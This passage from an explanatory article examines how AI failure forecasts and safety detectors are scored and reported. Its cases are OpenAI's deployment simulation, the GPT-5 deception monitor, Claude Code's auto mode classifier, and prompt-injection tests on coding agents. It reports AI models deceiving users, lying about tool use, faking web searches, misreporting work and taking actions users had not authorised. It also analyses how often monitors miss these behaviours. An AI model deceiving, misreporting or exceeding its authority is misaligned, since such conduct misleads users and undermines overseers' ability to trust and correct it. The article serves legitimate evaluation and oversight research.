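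If the evaluator calculates the reference using the base rate in the test data, the Brier skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. Using a base rate from earlier data avoids this problem.

### Forecasts that a failure will occur

A forecast that a kind of failure will be seen after release covers the whole release, and for minor failures it is nearly always true. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies and users receive 10 million replies in the first week, about 100 will contain it. Even a failure that occurs once in 2 million replies has a 99% chance of appearing that week.

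Suppose a forecaster names ten types of failure that a new model will show, and nine of them appear. Nine of the ten types seen after the previous release also appear. If every type on both lists is given a probability of 100%, both lists have a Brier score of 0.10, so the forecaster has no skill compared with copying the old list. Giving each type a 90% chance would have improved either score to 0.09.

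To show skill, the forecaster has to predict something that the old list gets wrong, such as which failure type will disappear, which new type will appear, or how far a rate will move. The forecaster should also name types that won't appear, because a list of expected failures alone can't show whether the forecaster can correctly rule failures out.

### Long-run average and persistence

Forecasts of a rate have two standard references. One is the long-run average of past rates. The other, called persistence, is the most recent rate. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes that one of these usually serves as the naive forecast in a skill score, and also considers a weighted combination of the two.

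The harder reference to beat depends on how the rate changes. The table gives two examples from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The figures are prohibited replies per 100,000, and the average is for the first three models.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Average | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
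| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 22.6 | 11.4 |

The rate for hate went up and down, so the average was closer to GPT-5.4's rate than the previous rate (the persistence forecast) was. The rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell steadily, so persistence was closer. Persistence was the better forecast for seven of the nine categories with published rates for all four models, so it is the stronger reference here.

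### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tested whether a developer can forecast a new model's failure rates before releasing it. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from the previous model's ChatGPT traffic, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader model check each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The share it marks in each category is the forecast.
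4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

The sample was about 1.3 million conversations from four models between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with file attachments, so the results mainly concern ordinary chat. Real conversations have the advantage that they rarely look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, but about 99% or more of the items in standard test suites.

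Eleven of the categories cover prohibited or harmful content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly cover misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have completed unfinished work. In GPT-5.4's traffic, their rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. All 20 categories occurred with both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast that each would recur would have been right every time.

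The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4: that the simulation would forecast its rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did, that the simulation would also forecast them better than a baseline called Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

Challenging Prompts is a set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the 20 categories. Failure rates on these prompts are much higher than in normal use, so the researchers converted them into estimates of normal-use rates. For each category, they fitted a line on a logarithmic scale to only three points, one for each earlier model.

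The hypothesis tests used negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithmic score applied to a rate. If a category occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate is r, the average score per reply is:

−(K × log r + (N − K) × log(1 − r)) / N

A forecast of zero would get an infinite score if a single case occurred, so the researchers added half a case to each count and one to each total before calculating rates.

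The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. One was in the conversion of the Challenging Prompts results. The other was GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

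| Version | Better than previous rate | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of an average result at least this favourable if the two methods were equally likely to come out ahead in each category. The corrected results don't support the hypothesis that the simulation beats the previous rate. They favour the simulation over Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

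A few common failures largely determine how the simulation compares with the previous rate. In the table, rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last column is the simulation's score minus the previous rate's score, multiplied by 10,000. A negative number means the simulation did better.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +10.0 |
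| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −9.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +5.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| Sum of all 20 | | | | +6.5 |

If the fabricated facts category were left out, the sum would favour the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) later warned that removing identifying details from conversations may cause false positives in this category, so grader error may have affected the result. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5, but this error barely affects the sum because extremism is so rare. A developer who cares most about rare, serious failures would need to score them separately.

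The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-release pairs. Some categories are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous rate.

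The third hypothesis held up, since an audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. This assumes the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. Predicting nothing new was also fairly safe, because the researchers know of only one new kind in these releases. This was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in hindsight that their audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release.

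### Where the forecasts went wrong

Calculator hacking also produced the largest error. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast, but only about three times GPT-5.2's rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error across the releases, a factor of 1.5, and notes that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

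To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own traffic, so differences between those replies and its real ones could not come from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently than in the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

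If the simulation has a steady bias, comparing two simulations can remove much of it. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.4 gave a forecast of 36.5 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 63.4. The simulation of GPT-5.2 had also been too low, at 37.6 against an actual 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer to 63.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise bases its forecast changes on a comparison of two simulations.

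Outside researchers can't use private traffic, so the study also used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. With these, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, correctly predicting which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

### Large changes and selection by outcome

The study's best results are for categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over three releases, the categories that Challenging Prompts covers had 13 such changes. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation got 4 of 4 right and Challenging Prompts got 2 of 4. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model had failed any of its extremism prompts.

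The simulation's 12 correct directions are unlikely to be luck, but simple rules also do well. Always predicting an increase would have been right 8 times out of 13. Another rule, which can be applied to the last two releases, predicts that each rate will reverse its last change. It would have been right for 7 of the 8 large changes, as many as the simulation. Nobody proposed this rule in advance, and eight cases are too few to recommend it, but its success suggests that some of these rates were returning to normal, which a forecaster could predict without running the new model.

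The simulation's rate forecasts for GPT-5.4 also look better when the rate changed a lot. They were more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI argues that large changes are the most important to forecast correctly. This is reasonable, since a developer needs a warning when a failure is about to become much more common.

But sorting categories by how much they changed puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, because a forecast of "no change" is always worse where the rate changed more. A forecaster who tossed a coin to predict whether each category's rate would double or halve would also seem to do better on large changes, despite having no information. The previous rate would always be more accurate where the rate stayed the same, but the coin would be more accurate half the time where the rate doubled. A method with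 an even chance of beating the previous rate in each category would do so in at least 8 of 11 categories about one time in nine.

A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change. The size of the forecast change is available in time, and sorting the GPT-5.4 categories that way gives a different picture:

| Categories sorted by | Simulation wins, change of 1.5 times or more | Simulation wins, smaller change |
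|---|---|---|
| Actual change | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Forecast change | 4 of 8 | 7 of 12 |

When the simulation predicted a large change, the previous rate was closer to the truth at least as often as the simulation's forecast was. These counts come from rounded rates, and a slightly lower cut-off would add two categories where the forecast was closer, hate and extremism. There are too few categories to rule out that the simulation is useful for spotting large changes, but the GPT-5.4 results don't show that it is. This problem affects the comparison with Challenging Prompts less, because that baseline doesn't assume that rates stay the same.

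A fair test would register a rule in advance and then score it on the next release. The rule might be that the simulation will predict more accurately than the previous rate wherever it forecasts at least a 1.5-fold change. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it said it could not fairly check them. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future system cards.

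## What a complete report contains and what developers publish

Readers can recheck OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 because the study gives the forecast, the outcome and the baseline for each category. A detector report that gives only a precision and a recall doesn't allow such a check, because the false positive rate also depends on the base rate p of the test set:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

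If a developer reports only the invented detector's precision of 75% and recall of 86%, a reader can't tell whether the detector is good, because that depends on the base rate. If 70% of the test sessions contained a failure, the detector wrongly flagged 67% of the sessions without one and barely beat random flagging. If only 20% contained a failure, it wrongly flagged 7% of the sessions without one and is a good detector.

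### The reporting list

Medical journals have dealt with incomplete test reports for decades. The first version of STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) appeared in 2003. *STARD 2015*, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. Sounderajah and colleagues published an AI version, STARD-AI, in 2025. *AUDIT-AI*, a planned study of detectors of AI-written text, paraphrases each of STARD-AI's 40 items.

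Nine items cover most of what a reader of an incident detector report needs. The last column gives the closest requirement in the medical standards.

| Item | What to state | Medical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of counting | Whether the detector judges actions, answers or sessions, and how long a typical session is | None |
| Event | What counts as a failure, including borderline cases | Definition and cut-offs of the reference standard |
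| Base rate | The share of units with a failure, in the test set and in deployment | Whether the data match the intended population (STARD-AI) |
| Counts | Hits, false alarms, misses and correct passes | Cross-tabulation of test results and reference standard |
| Flag rate | The share of units flagged, in the test set and in deployment | The cross-tabulation, for the test set only |
| Trivial baseline | Scores for flagging everything, flagging nothing and flagging at random | None |
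| Recall by severity | Hits and misses for each grade | Distribution of severity among patients with the condition |
| Labels | Who or what labelled the units, and whether they saw the detector's output | Same, plus the labellers' expertise (STARD-AI) |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for each rate | Same |

The counts are the most valuable item because a reader can use them to calculate the test set's base rate, the flag rate, the trivial baselines and every score in the report. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* gives this reason for requiring the full table in dental research.

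Two items, the unit being counted and the score of a trivial baseline, have no equivalent in STARD, the medical guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies. Most medical studies count patients, so the unit rarely needs explaining. The baseline can be worked out from the counts, but few readers will do so.

If there is room, evaluators should also follow STARD in stating how they chose the sample size, whether they fixed the detector's threshold in advance, and what they did with units that had no usable result. STARD-AI adds commercial interests, the software version, and whether the evaluators stored the model's outputs for others to audit.

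A checklist does not guarantee complete reports. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items after the 2003 version of STARD. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 radiology studies from 2015 and 2019 and found that fewer than 20% included the cross-tabulation. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. AI developers are therefore not unusual in omitting information, and they have no comparable standard for their monitors.

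### Four published evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accuracy figures for detectors they run on real activity. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that looks for deception in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the auto mode classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code, and in August it compared auto mode with human testers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

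| Item | GPT-5 monitor | Auto mode, March | Auto mode, August | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Response in production, conversation in validation | Action | Planted command | Action |
| Event | Deceptive response | Action the user had not authorised | Clearly dangerous command | Action on something outside the request |
| Base rate in the test set | Not given | Separate sets of harmless and dangerous actions | 100% | 56% |
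| Base rate in deployment | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not applicable |
| Counts | Not given | Rates and sample sizes | Hits and misses | All four |
| Flag rate in deployment | 2.1% of responses | About 0.4% of actions, if nearly all were harmless | 10% of sessions at one customer | Not applicable |
| Baseline | None | None | Human testers | The same agent without auto mode |
| Recall by severity | Not given | Not given | Not given | By risk level |
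| Labels | Source not given | Employees' denials and later flags | Known from planting | Fixed rules, applied by a model |
| Intervals | Not given | Not given | Not given | Given |

Some of the gaps leave the main result open to very different interpretations, while others matter little because a reader can fill them from other figures.

### The GPT-5 deception monitor

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, it estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. These give an F1 of 0.82, which is also what a rule that flags everything would score if 70% of the set was deceptive. The card doesn't give the set's size or its base rate, and the monitor's skill depends heavily on the base rate:

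| Share of the set that was deceptive | False positive rate | Peirce skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 84% | 0 |
| 70% | 46% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.84 |

In production, the monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. A flag rate is a weighted average of recall and the false positive rate, so if recall is well above 2.1%, the false positive rate must be below 2.1%. On real traffic, that rules out the rate of about 20% that a reader might guess by assuming the test set was evenly mixed, as many test sets are.

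If the monitor made errors at the same rates in validation and production, less than about 10% of the validation set was deceptive. Otherwise, the honest cases in the set were probably harder to classify than those in real traffic. Using harder cases would be sensible, because the test would be too easy if the honest conversations looked nothing like deception.

A mismatch in units could also explain the difference. The card describes validation on conversations but gives the production rate per response. This may just be loose wording. But if the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest responses and its errors were independent, about 18% of honest ten-response conversations would contain at least one false alarm.

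The 81% precision therefore may not apply to production. If the monitor's recall was 84% there too, its flags could mean any of the following:

| False positive rate in production | Share of responses that were deceptive | Precision in production |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 5% |

OpenAI could narrow this range by having people check a random sample of production flags and publishing the share they confirmed.

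The comparison between models is more reliable than the rate itself. The monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from o3, the previous reasoning model, so the flag rate fell by 56%. If the false positive rate was 1% on both models, actual deception would have fallen even more, from 4.6% to 1.3%, or by 71%. The comparison's main weakness is that it assumes the monitor has the same error rates on both models. If GPT-5's reasoning gave fewer clues to deception than o3's, the monitor would catch a smaller share of GPT-5's deception, and the improvement would look too large.

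OpenAI acknowledges that its precision and recall combine minor deception with more concerning kinds. It sorted the flags by type and found that all but one type had become less common. The exception was failing to cite sources when the system prompt required it, often when there was nothing relevant to cite. The card doesn't give recall for each type, so a reader can't tell whether the monitor catches 84% of the concerning cases or mostly catches trivial ones. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra improves on this by counting flags at each severity level, but those counts don't show what share of the cases at each level the monitor caught.

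Other figures in the card show that base rates can differ widely between tests and deployment. In tests designed to provoke deception, o3 deceived in 47% of impossible coding tasks, 61% of browsing tasks with broken tools and 87% of questions about a missing image. In production, the monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses.

The card gives a single accuracy figure for another detector, a model with web access that OpenAI used to look for factual errors. The detector agreed with human reviewers on 75% of the claims they checked. If the reviewers considered 80% of those claims correct, a detector that accepted every claim would have agreed with them more often. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that its detector tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did. This supports the detector, although inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that both missed.

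In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the card with more complete measurements of chain-of-thought monitoring on test tasks. The section summarises the results with g-mean squared, a score that gives random flagging some credit, but it also plots recall and the true negative rate. Readers can add those two rates and subtract 1 to get the Peirce score.

### Auto mode's first error rates

Auto mode checks actions in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or a no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier checks that action again, reasoning before it decides, so the second stage can remove flags but can't add any. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The intervals in the last row are calculated from the sample sizes.

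| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| 95% interval for both stages | 0.3% to 0.5% | 9% to 30% | 4% to 7% |

The figures for auto mode are much more informative than a precision and a recall would be, because they include a false positive rate from real traffic. Auto mode's Peirce score is about 0.83, which no trivial rule could reach. The fast filter alone would score slightly higher, at 0.85, but would block 21 times as many harmless actions.

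The main weakness is the sample of 52, which leaves an interval of 9% to 30% for the share of overeager actions that auto mode misses. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or it had been flagged afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed could not enter the set. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, its true miss rate is above 17%.

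Anthropic also used these cases to develop the classifier. It tuned the fast filter on them and used them to compare inputs, such as with and without the agent's own messages. The 17% is therefore probably somewhat optimistic. Anthropic says it will keep adding cases, and it could reserve some of the new ones for testing only.

The individual counts would help too. A miss rate of 17% is nine of 52 cases, but the fast filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 cases, which a single run can't produce, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. If the classifier sometimes gives different answers for the same action, readers should know how often.

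The synthetic test is larger, so its interval is narrower, but it covers only data leaks, and Anthropic generated the cases. Anthropic treats the 17% as "the honest number" rather than the more favourable 5.7%. It also examined the missed actions and found that in most of them the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. STARD-AI includes this kind of error analysis.

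Anthropic doesn't state how often Claude attempts an overeager action, so auto mode's precision is unknown. With 83% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate, about 68% of its blocks would be correct if one action in 100 was overeager, 17% if one in 1,000 was, and 2% if one in 10,000 was. Low precision might be acceptable, because a wrong block usually only makes the agent try again. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach, and the system escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

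A flag rate can mislead when the base rate is missing. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and took this as evidence that auto mode was useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. If Gusto's sessions are about that long, false positives alone could account for the 10%.

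### People compared with auto mode

For the August study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands. Its published figures give the full comparison:

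| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the planted commands and the testers caught 13.6%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. But every planted command was dangerous, so the study has no false positive rate for either. Rejecting prompts at random 13.6% of the time would have matched the testers' result, and blocking commands at random 89% of the time would have matched auto mode's.

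Other figures make both explanations unlikely. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts in real use, so even if every rejected action was harmless, their false positive rate would be about 3%. If the testers behaved similarly, their Peirce score was about 0.11, which is weak but better than chance. Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% in March would give it a score of about 0.89. That rate comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff, but the August version would need a far higher false positive rate to score as low as the testers.

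The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is close to the 3% rejection rate for ordinary prompts, so by then they were probably hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones. Auto mode's recall did not change with session length.

The size of the human deficit may not carry over to other settings. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files at risk, so they could have been less careful than a developer with a production database. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, while the real cases in the March test often depended on what the user had agreed to. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor repeated 20 commands about 50 times each, the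 89% would be a precise estimate for those 20 but a rougher one for dangerous commands in general.

The paired results also show that a human check after auto mode would add little. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack auto mode, and then strengthened the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks hidden from Anthropic, and auto mode now caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. But a classifier can also catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones, and Anthropic doesn't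 give the false positive rate before and after the change.

### Attack success rates for Codex and Claude Code

The August post also has a figure for Auto-review, a similar permission mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which tested both products on 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, running each scenario ten times. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks succeeded. None of the 720 attacks against each of three Claude models with auto mode succeeded.

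An attack fails if either the model or the detector stops it, so the attack success rate doesn't measure the detector's miss rate. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and turning it on prevented about 69% of those successes. That 69% is a rough estimate of Auto-review's recall on attacks that get past the model. A similar estimate isn't possible for auto mode, because only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against the Claude models without it, leaving almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

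A complete report would also give a false positive rate for both products from the same test. OpenAI did not help choose the scenarios, and Anthropic notes that a newer version of Auto-review, released the week before Anthropic's post, could change the results. But Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which should not have favoured the newer Claude models.

### The independent test of auto mode

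Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests where the agent could easily go too far. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling jobs, deleting branches of code, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how clearly they gave the instruction, how many items the wording could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each prompt, fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something:

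| | Unsafe action | Safe action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 115 | 89 | 204 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

Auto mode's precision was 55%, close to the base rate of 56%. It blocked 49 actions, of which 27 were unsafe, and blocking 49 at random would have stopped 27.5 unsafe ones on average. Its recall was 19% (95% interval 13% to 26%) and its false positive rate was 20%, so its Peirce score was about zero. The result was no better for the 160 actions the classifier itself evaluated, where recall was 30% and the false positive rate was 32%.

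Because the paper gives the counts for each task, a reader can also check whether pooling affected the result.

| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | Peirce skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 | 0.36 |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 | −0.08 |
| Removing files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 | −0.18 |

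Auto mode had some skill at recognising unsafe job cancellations. This doesn't show in the pooled score because auto mode blocked 32% of the actions on services, where only 9% were unsafe, and 8% of the actions on files, where 95% were unsafe. Random blocking at the same rate within each task would have stopped about 20 unsafe actions. Auto mode stopped 27, a modest gain that came nearly all from job cancellations. The negative scores for files and services mean little because so few file actions were safe and so few service actions were unsafe.

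The results by risk level are another reason to report both error rates. When a mistake could do more damage, auto mode blocked a larger share of both unsafe and safe actions. Its recall rose from 12% to 25%, which would look like an improvement if reported alone, but its false positive rate also rose, from 9% to 35%.

Ji and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of single actions. They had Claude Opus apply the rules to each action, and a person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44 (88%). They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this check. With only two categories, 88% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.76, so they probably compared the four cells of the table. That would make the labels look more reliable than they are, because the cells depend partly on whether auto mode blocked the action, which the logs record and nobody has to judge.

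As Ji and colleagues say, the 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Their prompts put permitted and forbidden items close together, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Their test also predates the August study. It is good evidence that auto mode's recall depends heavily on the type of request and that users shouldn't rely on auto mode to resolve an ambiguous instruction. It doesn't measure what share of overeager actions auto mode misses in everyday use.

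### Reasons for publishing less

Developers have good reasons for some of these gaps. Serious cases are hard to collect. Anthropic says its set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label the attempt. User conversations are private, so a developer may be unable to release the data behind its figures. Publishing recall for each type of attack could also help an attacker choose the type a detector is most likely to miss.

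A developer can still publish the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives), the base rate of the test set and an uncertainty interval, which reveal nothing about individual users and little that an attacker could use. For sensitive breakdowns, a developer could publish only recall by severity and let an outside evaluator see the results by type.

Publishing a detector's weaknesses can also hurt its developer. After Anthropic published its 17% miss rate, Ji and colleagues set it beside their own 81% in their paper's abstract. They warn that the two rates aren't comparable, but hurried readers may remember only the numbers. Anthropic would have avoided the comparison by publishing nothing, so readers who treat every disclosed weakness as a scandal give developers a reason to disclose less. A 17% miss rate published with the sample size and an explanation of how the cases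 were chosen is more useful than an F1 of 0.95 published without them.

Detectors also change faster than medical tests. Anthropic strengthened auto mode within five months of its first figures, and fully evaluating every version would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to publish the full list for major versions and, after smaller changes, rerun the same test set and report the new counts.

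### A model report on the invented detector

The team tested version 2 of the detector on 1,000 coding sessions drawn at random from one product's 50,000 September sessions. The detector gives one verdict per session, and a typical session has 60 actions. A session contains a failure if the agent misreports its work or changes something the user didn't ask it to change. Wrong answers that the agent describes as uncertain don't count. A failure is serious if the user can't undo the harm or if it affects other people.

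Two reviewers labelled every session without seeing the detector's verdicts. They agreed that 660 sessions contained a failure and 260 did not, and a third reviewer settled the other 80. The third reviewer also checked every failure that either of the first two had graded serious. The team fixed the definitions, the detector's threshold and the choice of the Peirce score before labelling began.

| | Minor failure | Serious failure | No failure | Total |
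|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 592 | 8 | 200 | 800 |
| Passed | 88 | 12 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 20 | 300 | 1,000 |

The base rate was 70% (95% interval 67% to 73%). Since the sample was random, this also estimates the failure rate for all of September's sessions. The detector flagged 80% of the sample and 80% of all 50,000 sessions.

| Measure | Detector | 95% interval | Flag 80% at random | Flag everything |
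|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all failures | 86% | 83% to 88% | 80% | 100% |
| Recall, minor failures | 87% | 84% to 89% | 80% | 100% |
| Recall, serious failures | 40% | 22% to 61% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 67% | 61% to 72% | 80% | 100% |
| Precision | 75% | 72% to 78% | 70% | 70% |
| Peirce skill score | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The detector distinguishes failed sessions from others slightly better than chance, and its F1 of 0.80 is below the 0.82 it would get by flagging every session. On a product where 20% of sessions fail, its precision would be about 24% if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. The team has not tested it on other products or on tasks other than coding.

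The team will not use the detector to decide which sessions reviewers can skip, because 12 of the 20 serious failures were among the 200 sessions that it passed.
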